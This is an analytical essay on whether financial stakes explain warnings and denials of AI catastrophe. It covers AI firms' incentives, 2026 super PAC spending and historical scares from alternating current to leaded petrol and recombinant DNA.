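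Nvidia has become the world's most valuable company by making the chips that power AI, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). A chip maker would profit most if the public thought AI was extremely powerful and entirely safe. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if governments capped the size of training runs, and export controls have already reduced its income. In April 2025 the US government restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for that quarter. In June its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said about AI. Yet that November Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so it now also gains when Anthropic does well.

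Developers that release their models openly have more to fear from liability than those that don't. OpenAI can monitor how customers use its models and cut off anyone who misuses them. A company that has published a model's files can do neither, so it might stop publishing if a law held it responsible for later misuse or required it to be able to switch the model off. Meta had another reason to defend open release. It earned its money from advertising, so it could give models away to take customers from rivals that charged for theirs.

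A pause or a cap on computing power would hurt a laboratory that is behind more than any other rule, because it might fix the present ranking in place. A laboratory can also gain by discrediting a competitor's warnings if those warnings attract customers, for instance if people choose Anthropic because it seems more careful.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for a decade, shows how hard it is to separate such interests from belief. In 2023 he called the idea of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous" and accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would end open development. He had joined Meta in 2013, before the fear of superintelligence became widely known, so the timing of his statements is little evidence of whether his job shaped them. His statements since he left at the end of 2025 are better evidence, because he kept saying the same things when Meta no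 longer paid him. But he left to found a company developing an alternative to large language models, and it will do best if he is right that they are a dead end.

### Rivals for attention and grants

Researchers and campaigners who study AI's present harms have a different stake. They mostly want stricter rules, so a law that hurt Nvidia or Meta would not harm them. They would lose attention and funding if officials and donors decided that extinction was the more urgent problem.

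After the Future of Life Institute called for a moratorium in March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that its letter ignored harm that AI companies were already causing. Gebru had criticised large language models well before this rivalry became prominent. She lost her job at Google in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper about them, though Google maintained that she had resigned. This is good evidence that she meant what she wrote about present harms, but it has little bearing on whether a future system could escape control, which was not the paper's subject.

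Both groups now have substantial funding. In October 2025 ten American foundations announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme on subjects such as democracy, education and work. That is about $100 million a year, roughly what Coefficient Giving spends on AI, so each group has something to gain by persuading donors that the other has the wrong priorities. Authors also compete for readers. In 2025 Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*, which treats predictions of doom as hype, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

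Investors can use the campaigners' argument that extinction is a distraction, much as Yandle's bootleggers used the Baptists' moral arguments. The coalition would be weak, however, because its members agree only that legislators should ignore extinction. An investor who quotes Gebru against a law on catastrophic risk will probably oppose her on the next law about discrimination.

### Campaign money in 2026

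The dispute over regulation became a contest between donors in August 2025, when Leading the Future launched as a *super PAC*, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections but must name its donors and may not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the group would follow the position of David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. A rival network called Public First followed within months. Each network has one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans.

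Four people supplied almost all of Leading the Future's money. The committee's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers August to December 2025, lists $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz, attributed equally to the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $12.5 million each from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The AI company Perplexity gave $100,000. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million between them in February 2026. By the end of March the committee had raised $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, and $75 million of it came from these four. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that the committee reported no new donations between July and September.

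Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) quotes a larger figure from the committee's organisers, a total of more than $140 million in April for the committee and its affiliates. Some of the difference may be pledges, or money given to Build American AI, an affiliate that does not have to name its donors.

The sources of Public First's money are harder to trace. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers April to June, lists $1 million from Amodei and a total of about $2.2 million from five other Anthropic employees. A Google DeepMind engineer gave $250,000. A member of OpenAI's technical staff gave $5,000, while the company's president and his wife gave $25 million to the other side. But Public First Action, a non-profit group that can keep its donors secret, gave about $24 million of the roughly $30 million that the network's three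 super PACs had raised from outside the network by the end of September.

Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million in two equal donations, on the condition that none of it is used to influence an election (Anthropic, 2026). Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* pointed out that several newspapers had assumed the first donation would pay for campaigning. The condition may have little effect, though, because a group that receives $20 million for public education can move up to $20 million of its other money from education to elections, if it had planned to spend that much on education anyway.

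Most of the other donors are unknown. In June 2026 Public First Action announced that it had raised $80 million, of which only the first $20 million had come from Anthropic. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised this secrecy. The criticism deserves some weight because Transformer's own main funder also pays for much of the work on AI safety.

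| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, and one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Largest named donors | Andreessen and Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg and Anna Brockman ($12.5 million each) | Anthropic employees (about $3.4 million in total) |
| Affiliate with undisclosed donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |
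| Spent for or against candidates by early December 2026 | $37.6 million | $26.4 million |
| Largest item | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $15.0 million for Alex Bores |

The spending figures in the table come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and Transformer's trackers, all based on federal filings. White (2026) calculated in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* that smaller groups brought the total for all AI committees to $79 million across 68 seats by 3 November.

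Bores was running in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York. He had co-written the state's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future wanted to make an example of him. Some of its ads attacked him over a former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. Those ads did not have to persuade anyone that AI was safe. Bores lost in June, although his supporters had spent far more. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

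After that the industry became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending up to late October had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's biggest exception was the South Carolina Senate race, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First had mixed results. It spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques of Alabama through his Republican primary, but he lost in November. In Colorado it spent about $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans, who lost his seat (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*).

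These results are weak evidence of what voters think of the danger. Democrats won control of Congress, and most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that less than 0.5 per cent of voters in one national poll named AI or data centres as their most important issue. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but Americans who opposed having one near their homes mainly gave Gallup the environment and their quality of life as reasons.

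The donations are also weak evidence of what the donors believe. Suppose a group of investors holds AI shares worth $10 billion, and a strict law would cut their value by a tenth, or $1 billion. Spending $50 million against the law would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of the law passing by five percentage points. Anthropic's $40 million is about 0.004 per cent of the company's value, which is close to $1 trillion. Both sums are small enough that either financial interest alone or sincere belief could explain them.

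Anthropic's requests are more revealing than the size of its gifts. When it announced its July donation, the company called for independent testing of dangerous models and a way to block their release. Both would restrict its own business. It also called for tighter controls on chip exports and measures against *distillation*, the practice of training a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one. These last two measures would mainly hurt its competitors, though Anthropic defends them as matters of national security.

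### Accusation as a political weapon

In October 2025 Jack Clark of Anthropic published a speech in which he said he was deeply afraid and compared AI to a shape in a child's dark bedroom that turns out to be a real creature when the light goes on. Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was harming start-ups.

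Clark made a claim about AI systems, and Sacks replied with a claim about Anthropic. Part of Sacks's claim can be checked. State legislators introduced about a thousand AI bills in 2025, many of them on deepfakes, chatbots or discrimination, and one company can hardly have been behind most of those.

Amodei replied a week later. He pointed out that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that California's new law exempted them. He added that Anthropic had given up revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. The point about customers is good, since Anthropic would lose sales if regulation put those start-ups out of business. But it does not apply to start-ups that build competing models, which are the ones that regulatory capture would target.

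Sacks had interests of his own. The New York Times reported that November that he still held stakes in 449 companies with ties to AI, partly through his venture capital firm. His spokeswoman said that he had complied with the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money. His holdings no more disprove his charge than Anthropic's share price disproves Clark's warning. But Kuran and Sunstein would call such an accusation by a senior official a tax on agreeing with Clark. The government buys AI and decides which companies may sell what to whom, so other executives who shared his fear had a new reason to keep quiet about it.

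In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI used the courts to ask about its critics' motives. It sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven non-profit groups. That October, Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, which had campaigned for California's law, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had delivered one to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. In it, OpenAI demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, later said that insurers had refused to cover his organisation because of the dispute.

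Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had supported Musk's side in the case and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding it. The question was reasonable, because Musk owned a competing AI company and the public would have wanted to know if he had been secretly paying OpenAI's critics. He had openly given money to the Future of Life Institute, one of the seven, a decade earlier. Encode denied that he funded it. A list of donors could have answered the question, but messages to legislators about a safety law had little to do with Musk's lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that the affair "doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

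Campaigners for regulation also attack motives. Guardrails Alliance's *Who's behind it* presents Andreessen as "Subject #001", in the style of a police file, and tells visitors that "the same people getting rich from AI are buying the rules". It lists his donations and his firm's investments but does not answer his arguments.

### Andreessen's use of the theories

Andreessen has used two of the academic theories against people who raise alarms. In his post *Availability Cascades*, which does not mention AI, he calls Kuran and Sunstein's article the most important paper he has come across in twenty years. He writes that activists, experts, professors and non-profit groups exist to start cascades, in the hope of winning money, prestige and power. But he also grants that an important subject can set off a cascade as easily as a trivial one, describes start-up founders as availability entrepreneurs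 too, and admits that he is trying to start a cascade himself.

Andreessen left out Kuran and Sunstein's points that many such people are sincere and that social pressure can also hide a real danger. He lists booms among the things a cascade can produce. The rush to invest in AI might be one, since an investor who doubts it may not want to look foolish in front of colleagues.

His 2023 essay on AI, which used Yandle's theory of coalitions, was harsher. He argued that anyone who receives a salary or a grant to promote fear of AI is probably a bootlegger. This stretches the term, since Yandle's bootlegger profits from the law itself. A Baptist minister who preaches against drink is also paid a salary, and would be paid it even if the shops stayed open on Sunday. A safety researcher may be closer to the minister, or to an agency that hopes a new law will bring it more staff. Leading the Future's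 donors fit Yandle's definition at least as well as safety researchers do, because the rules they want would directly affect the value of what they own.

### Sceptics without a stake

Not everyone who doubts the danger has such a motive. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky in a long series of blog posts. Yudkowsky thought that one AI project might improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson replied that growth had usually come from many small innovations that spread between organisations, so a single project was unlikely to get so far ahead. Hanson had no AI company to protect, and he could have pleased more of his friends on the blog they both wrote for by agreeing with Yudkowsky.

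In 2009 a panel of AI researchers met at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term future of their field, and reported general scepticism about an "intelligence explosion" of the kind Yudkowsky feared. Its members earned their living from AI research and might have worried that alarm would damage their funding. But they met six years before OpenAI was founded, so the fortunes that investors now stand to lose cannot explain their scepticism.

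Some of the best sceptical arguments concern the quality of the evidence. In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examined experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. They pointed out that a forecaster can estimate a risk from how often similar events have happened, as insurers do, or from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. There are no past cases of extinction by AI and no such theory of it, so the estimates rest on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should not base restrictive policies on these estimates.

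Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have some stake in the argument, because they wrote a book called *AI Snake Oil* and would find it embarrassing to change their minds. But readers can check without trusting them whether forecasts of AI catastrophe rest on past cases or a tested theory. The best reply to their criticism of these forecasts is that an estimate without solid evidence could be too low as easily as too high, and that a government that waits for better numbers is also taking a risk.

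Doubts about what AI can do have held up less well than doubts about the forecasts. Anthropic reported in 2026 that one of its models had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system. Sceptics now have to argue that people will keep control of AI systems or that society will adapt in time, because they can no longer argue that the systems are too weak to do much harm.

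## In earlier scares over industrial products, did interest go with false alarm?

Nobody can yet check whether warnings of an AI catastrophe are right. Older warnings about electricity, chemicals and vaccines are easier to judge, because people have used the products for decades and lawsuits and archives have made many private papers public. Eight episodes have left enough evidence to compare. They include both warnings and denials from people with a stake in the outcome.

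### Edison, Brown and alternating current

In 1888 Thomas Edison and George Westinghouse were competing to light American cities. Edison's companies sold direct current, which flows in one direction, at low voltage. Westinghouse sold alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. Transformers could raise its voltage for transmission and lower it again for customers' lamps, so Westinghouse needed far less copper wire and could supply houses miles from a power station. An Edison station could reach only about a mile.

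High-voltage wires killed several New Yorkers that spring. In June an engineer named Harold Brown wrote a letter to the New York Post naming three of the dead, including a boy who had touched a loose telegraph wire. He called alternating current "damnable", accused companies of using it to save money on copper, and asked the city to ban it above 300 volts, which would have removed its main advantage. But he blamed nearly all the deaths from street lighting on a different, pulsating current.

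Edison lent Brown his laboratory and an assistant. At a public demonstration in July, Brown gave a dog shocks of up to 1,000 volts of direct current, which it survived, and then killed it with 330 volts of alternating current. He also promoted alternating current for New York's new electric chair. In a circular letter he put "executioner's current" in bold type, as Hughes (1958) recounts in *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current*.

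In December 1888 Brown denied in a letter to the New York Times that he had ever worked for Edison or an Edison company. On 27 March 1889 he wrote to Edison asking for $5,000, which would "apparently" come from Thomson-Houston, another of Westinghouse's competitors. In return he offered to get overhead alternating-current circuits shut off across the state, "head off investors, and prick the bubble". In another letter that month he had told Edison that, as an expert advising the city of Scranton, he had pressed it to prohibit alternating current at higher voltages. In a letter of 13 May he thanked Edison for a note that had settled the matter and reported that the state now had Westinghouse machines for its executions.

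The New York Sun printed 45 letters to and from Brown in August 1889. Hughes considers them authentic, partly because Brown offered a $500 reward for the conviction of whoever had stolen papers from his desk. Hughes could not find the original letter to Edison in Edison's archives, but Rutgers University has since published the March letter from Edison's 1889 files.

Brown took help from companies that stood to profit from his warning, and he hid that help. This does not prove he disbelieved the warning. Historians have found no link between him and Edison before his first letter. He also challenged Westinghouse to a duel in which each man would take shocks from the current he defended. Westinghouse declined, as Brown must have expected, so the offer carried little risk for him.

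Edison was probably sincere in warning about alternating current. In a private letter in 1886, he predicted that Westinghouse would kill a customer within six months of installing a system of any size. He wrote in *The Dangers of Electric Lighting* (1889) that his company had bought the patents for an alternating system, and that its minutes recorded his protest. If he had cared only about profit, he might have used the patents. In 1890, after Edison had lost control of the company, it began to develop alternating-current equipment despite the warning.

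The danger was partly real. In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks was electrocuted in the wires above a Manhattan street. At the same voltage, ordinary alternating current stops a heart more easily than direct current. But Brown claimed that alternating current had killed thirty people, and Westinghouse's investigators, who were not neutral, found only one death that it might have caused. Edison wanted to ban alternating current and thought that burying the wires would make them more dangerous. Cities buried them anyway, companies improved the insulation, and alternating current became the standard.

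The companies that denied the danger also had money at stake. One of them went to court to keep its badly insulated lines above the streets and claimed they were perfectly safe.

### Love Canal and Alar

Lois Gibbs had no product to sell. She lived near Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York, where the Hooker Chemical Company had buried more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste between 1942 and 1953. Hooker then sold the site to the local school board for one dollar, and a school and more than 200 houses were built there. The canal overflowed in 1976, and newspapers reported foul smells, black sludge and burned children. Gibbs, whose son had fallen ill after starting at the school, began going door to door in 1978 and became president of the homeowners' association.

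Kuran and Sunstein use Love Canal as their main example of a harmful availability cascade. New York's health commissioner spoke of a "great and imminent peril", and the governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families at state expense. In 1980 newspapers covered a study that reported damaged chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the study, and they later rejected it. That May, residents held two federal officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Follow-up studies found no abnormal pattern of illness, and Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody has proved the site posed a significant risk to anyone.

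Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), list Love Canal among real risks. Their disagreement with Kuran and Sunstein is partly about definitions. Hansen and Tickner call a risk real when people came into contact with a hazard, while Kuran and Sunstein look for people who became ill. Later research has not quite settled the matter. In 2011 New York's health department reported about 40 per cent more premature births than expected among children born at Love Canal before the evacuation, an excess barely large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

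The Love Canal residents had a financial stake in the alarm, because the government bought the homes of families it relocated. But Gibbs was worried about her son before anyone had offered to buy homes. Hooker's parent company, Occidental, had more money at risk than any resident. It eventually paid $20 million to residents, $98 million to the state and $129 million to the federal government.

The campaign against Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples to keep them on the tree, provides better evidence of a financial motive. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, estimated that Alar would give cancer to between 4,700 and 6,200 preschool children, or about one in 4,200 of those exposed. The television programme 60 Minutes showed an apple marked with a skull and crossbones. Schools stopped serving apples, and growers in Washington State lost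 at least $125 million in six months.

The Environmental Protection Agency put the risk at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000, which would mean roughly 80 to 100 cases among the same number of children. A United Nations panel concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people. Two scientists, David Rall and Philip Landrigan, answered in 1998 that the case against it had rested on "solid science". Alar does contain a small amount of a substance that caused tumours in rodents at high doses. The dispute is mainly about the size of the risk, and the campaigners' estimate was far higher than everyone else's.

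Their publicist, David Fenton, later wrote in a memorandum that he had designed the campaign to bring money back to the group, and that it had brought in $700,000. The Wall Street Journal published the memorandum that October. But a publicist who wants new clients has reason to boast, and the memorandum is not evidence that the scientists disbelieved their own estimate. Uniroyal, which made Alar, had the opposite financial interest, and its position was closer to the truth.

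Love Canal and Alar have become stock examples of overreaction, and Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) used both again in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*. But the usual account also relies on interested sources. Kuran and Sunstein took much of their story from a 1995 book by Aaron Wildavsky, who had been attributing fears of pollution to the needs of sectarian groups since 1982. For Love Canal they also cite *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* by the American Council on Science and Health. The council, which has taken money from chemical companies, charges there that in some scares the accusers "knew or should have known" that there was no risk. Its funding does not make its facts wrong, but a charge of bad faith needs evidence about the people accused, whether the council is making the charge or facing it.

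### The MMR vaccine

In February 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a researcher at the Royal Free Hospital in London, published a paper in The Lancet about 12 children with bowel problems, most of whom had autism. Some of their parents or doctors recalled that the first signs had appeared within two weeks of the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Wakefield and his co-authors did not claim to have proved a connection, but at a press conference Wakefield recommended giving children three separate vaccines instead.

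The journalist Brian Deer discovered that a solicitor preparing to sue the vaccine's makers had hired Wakefield in 1996, two years before the paper. According to records Deer later obtained, the lawyers paid Wakefield more than £435,000 in fees from public legal aid. Wakefield had also applied in 1997 for a patent covering a possible rival measles vaccine. He disclosed neither of these interests in the paper.

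The dates suggest that Wakefield's suspicion did not come from the money. He had been investigating measles virus as a cause of bowel disease since the early 1990s, and in 1995 he published a study that linked bowel disease to measles vaccination. The solicitor probably chose him because of this work, as the trade association chose Ruth. But his claim about autism came after the payments began. In 2010 Britain's General Medical Council found that he had acted dishonestly and removed him from the medical register, and The Lancet retracted the paper. Wakefield has always denied wrongdoing.

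Several large studies found no association between the vaccine and autism, and in 2004 ten of his twelve co-authors withdrew support for that interpretation. By then, the share of two-year-olds in England who had received the vaccine had fallen from about 92 to 80 per cent.

The makers of the MMR vaccine had an obvious interest in denying that the vaccine was dangerous, and so did the health officials who had recommended it to millions of families. Both were right, and parents who distrusted them because of their interests were more likely to leave their children unprotected.

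### DuPont changes its position

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Neither had a competing product. They later gained standing, including a share of the 1995 Nobel Prize, but could not have counted on that in 1974.

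DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they were harmful. It spent the next decade arguing that the evidence was not good enough, and helped set up an industry alliance against further regulation. In 1986 it accepted the idea of international limits. Yet on 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Less than three weeks later, after a panel of scientists had reported that the ozone layer was already thinning, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

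DuPont may have been keeping its promise once the evidence arrived, or it may have sided with environmental campaigners because it stood to profit from regulation. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont expected to do well from substitutes, which would sell for several times the price of CFCs, and that an international agreement would force its competitors to switch as well. DuPont had a clear motive for its earlier denial, since it would have lost sales and had nothing to replace them with. Its motive for changing position is much less certain, because new evidence and a new commercial opportunity appeared in the same few years.

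The danger from CFCs was real. Governments agreed to limit them in 1987 and later banned them almost entirely, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Some writers dismissed the danger as a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner found the ozone layer on a list of supposedly unnecessary scares published in 1994, six years after DuPont gave up that argument.

### Tobacco and leaded petrol

The clearest proof of deceit comes from the cigarette industry, which denied a danger. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, who linked smoking to lung cancer in Britain in 1950, had no evident stake in the result, and Doll gave up cigarettes because of it. In January 1954 the American cigarette companies, whose sales the finding threatened, published a statement that promised research and said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer.

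Lawsuits and leaks in the 1990s made public millions of pages of tobacco companies' internal papers. In 1961 a scientist at Philip Morris had listed cancer-causing substances in smoke. A 1969 memorandum from Brown & Williamson contained the sentence "Doubt is our product". In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had knowingly deceived the public for decades. The evidence against them is much stronger than Brown's letters or Fenton's memorandum, which show what the writers hoped to gain but not that they knew their claims were false. Kuran and Sunstein put American deaths from tobacco at about 400,000 a year, and cite the neglect of tobacco as a reason to worry less about waste dumps.

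The makers of leaded petrol also denied a real danger. In the early 1920s General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and formed the Ethyl Corporation with Standard Oil to sell the compound. In October 1924 five workers at a refinery in New Jersey died of lead poisoning. Thomas Midgley, the engineer who had discovered the compound's use, washed his hands in it before reporters and said he was taking no risk, although he had needed a long rest the year before to recover from lead poisoning.

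Midgley's demonstration shows that a person's willingness to take a risk can mislead others about what he believes. By handling a poison in public, Midgley appeared to believe it was safe, and perhaps he thought that brief contact was. But he knew from experience that working with lead could make him ill, which the reporters did not know.

The physiologist Yandell Henderson and the physician Alice Hamilton told a government conference in 1925 that leaded petrol would endanger the public. For the next forty years most of the research on the subject came from Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on money from Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont. Kehoe held that a certain amount of lead in the body was natural and harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that people carried far more lead than their ancestors had, and he soon lost a research contract with the petroleum industry.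 The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars.

### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA combined from different organisms. They feared, for example, that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. Berg had already postponed an experiment of his own. As far as anyone knows, scientists observed the pause until February 1975, when about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions suited to the risk.

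The signatories gave up time in a competitive field, and a warning about their own experiments seemed more likely to bring them trouble than money. They did have some interests, since scientists who propose rules can influence them. Critics later argued that Asilomar kept the decision with researchers and away from legislators. Lawyers at the meeting also told participants they could be liable if somebody became ill. Two of the signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had invented the basic technique. Stanford University applied for a patent on it in November 1974, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. But this commercial interest favoured doing the experiments, so it does not explain why anyone would want to stop them.

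The danger seems to have been much smaller than they feared. In the late 1970s government scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The National Institutes of Health, which had issued strict rules in 1976, began to relax them within a few years, and nobody is known to have fallen ill from such an organism. James Watson, who had signed the letter, soon regretted it. The precautions may explain some of the good safety record, but the mouse experiment is evidence that the original fear was excessive.

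### Interest and danger compared

Sorting these episodes takes some judgement, because several campaigns combined a sound claim with an exaggerated one. The table therefore lists claims rather than people.

| | Real danger | Exaggerated danger |
|---|---|---|
| Warning from people with a stake | Edison and Brown on badly insulated wires; residents on the leaking waste at Love Canal; DuPont on CFCs from March 1988 | Edison and Brown on alternating current in general; the campaign against Alar; Wakefield on MMR |
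| Warning from people with little or no stake | Molina and Rowland on CFCs; Doll and Hill on smoking; Henderson, Hamilton and Patterson on lead | Berg and colleagues on recombinant DNA |
| Denial from people with a stake | Cigarette companies; Ethyl; DuPont on CFCs before March 1988; New York lighting companies on their wires | Uniroyal on Alar; the makers of MMR; Westinghouse on alternating current in general |

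People with a stake gave both true and false warnings, and some of their denials were correct.

The evidence of motive is strongest for Brown, Wakefield and the cigarette companies, whose private papers or payments are known. It is weakest for DuPont's change of position and for the residents of Love Canal, where the evidence is mostly that they stood to benefit. Love Canal could also go partly in the other column, since some of the residents' claims about illness were wrong.

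Counting these entries can't show that interested warnings are false about half the time, because the cases became famous for reasons connected with how they turned out. Suppose people with a stake raise 200 alarms, of which 100 are false. Historians learn about the stake only if somebody sues or leaks documents, and this happens with 40 of the false alarms but only 10 of the true ones, because few people investigate a campaigner who was right. The historians would have 50 documented cases, and 80 per cent of them would be false alarms, although only 50 per cent of all the alarms were false.

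Dull cases are missing too, because nobody wrote books about them. In such a case, a manufacturer might complain about a competitor's faulty valve and the competitor would quietly replace it.

### Studies of true and false alarms

Researchers have twice tried to be more systematic. The sociologist Allan Mazur examined 31 warnings about technology and health that caused public controversy in the United States between 1948 and 1971, and judged them by what scientists knew decades later. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Resources' review of his book of the same name, reports that 18 were valid and 13 were not.

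Mazur found that warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government agent or a citizens' group. They were also more often true when they appeared on their own rather than amid other health scares. Warnings that campaigners or journalists had worked hard to promote were as likely to be true as those that received routine coverage, so hiring a publicist was not in itself a reason to doubt the figures on Alar.

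A warning's source is only a rough guide to its author's interests. Campaign groups need donations, but scientists need grants too. Institutions may produce better warnings because their staff check their work more carefully. Rachel Carson is an important exception. As Resources points out, she was writing as a journalist and a citizen when she warned about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring*, and her readers had recently lived through a false alarm about cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide.

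Hansen and Tickner started instead with warnings that somebody had called false. Their study is a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a report mostly about dangers that governments ignored for too long. For its first volume on the subject, published in 2001, the agency had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution and received none it considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner then searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation.

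They counted a case as a false positive only if a government had acted against the supposed danger and later evidence showed, with at least 67 per cent confidence, that the danger did not exist. Four cases met this standard. In 1976 the American government began to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. It also required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, was slow to permit the irradiation of food, and had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 against a blight that did not return.

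Of the other 84 cases, Hansen and Tickner judged 28 to be real risks and 32 to be undecided. In 11 nobody had regulated anything, in 7 the critics had defined the risk too narrowly, and in 6 a measure against one risk threatened to create another. They conclude that false positives are "few and far between" and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution.

That conclusion depends heavily on the definition. MMR does not count as a false positive, because no government restricted the vaccine, but it was certainly a false alarm. Alar is among the 6 cases where one risk replaced another. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, the total would rise from 4 to 15, but at least one of them, about the Dalkon Shield contraceptive device, was well founded. The 32 undecided cases could change the result even more. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers would sort some cases differently.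 They rate the flavouring monosodium glutamate a real risk, for example, while most food regulators consider it safe in normal amounts.

The 88 cases came largely from a few books by critics of regulation, who had chosen them to make a point, so 4 in 88 is not the share of warnings that turn out to be false. Hansen and Tickner suspect that some industries deliberately spread stories of overregulation, and cite leaked documents as evidence. Their own chapter appeared in a report by an environmental agency that favours precaution. Still, they show that calling a scare false is often premature, and that readers should be as careful with lists of false alarms as with the alarms.

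Neither study compares the truth of warnings with the interests behind them. To do that, researchers would have to draw warnings at random from old newspapers or official files. One group would then record each speaker's stake without knowing the outcome, while another judged the danger without knowing the stake.

### The closest precedent for AI companies' warnings

The biologists of 1974 most closely resemble the heads of AI companies, because they warned about a danger that their own work might create and that nobody had yet seen. They too faced suspicion that they wanted to write the rules themselves, but their position was easier in most other respects.

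For about seven months, the biologists stopped the experiments they considered most dangerous, and so did their competitors in other countries. Anthropic acted alone when it delayed training its next model. Most American biologists also relied on the National Institutes of Health for money, and it could enforce rules by threatening to withdraw grants. AI companies raise money from many investors, and no single investor could stop the others.

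The biologists had less to gain from frightening people than AI companies do, because in 1974 there was no biotechnology industry whose share prices a warning might raise. They also had less to lose by waiting, and they could test some of the dangers they feared on mice. A company can test its current AI model, but a harmless result is weak evidence that a more capable model it has not yet built will be safe.

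DuPont, a manufacturer with shareholders, is more like the AI companies. But CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and by the time it agreed to stop making them, it expected to sell substitutes. Anthropic and OpenAI have no substitute for AI to sell. Edison is the better comparison for some of their requests. When Anthropic asks for tighter limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, it may be right about the danger, as Edison was about the wires, but the limits would mostly hurt its competitors.

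## Are warnings about AI like the panics over comics, games and social media?

Electricity and pesticides can kill people, but the usual fear about new media is that they will corrupt or damage the young. In 1941 the American pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and she compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. Many parents today would be glad if their children listened to a radio play instead of using their phones. People who think the danger of AI is exaggerated often expect warnings about it to look as quaint one day as Preston's does now.

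### Orben's cycle of technology panics

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben uses Preston's study to introduce her explanation of why such fears keep returning. She compares researchers to Sisyphus, who in Greek myth had to push a boulder up a hill forever because it always rolled back down. Her cycle has four stages.

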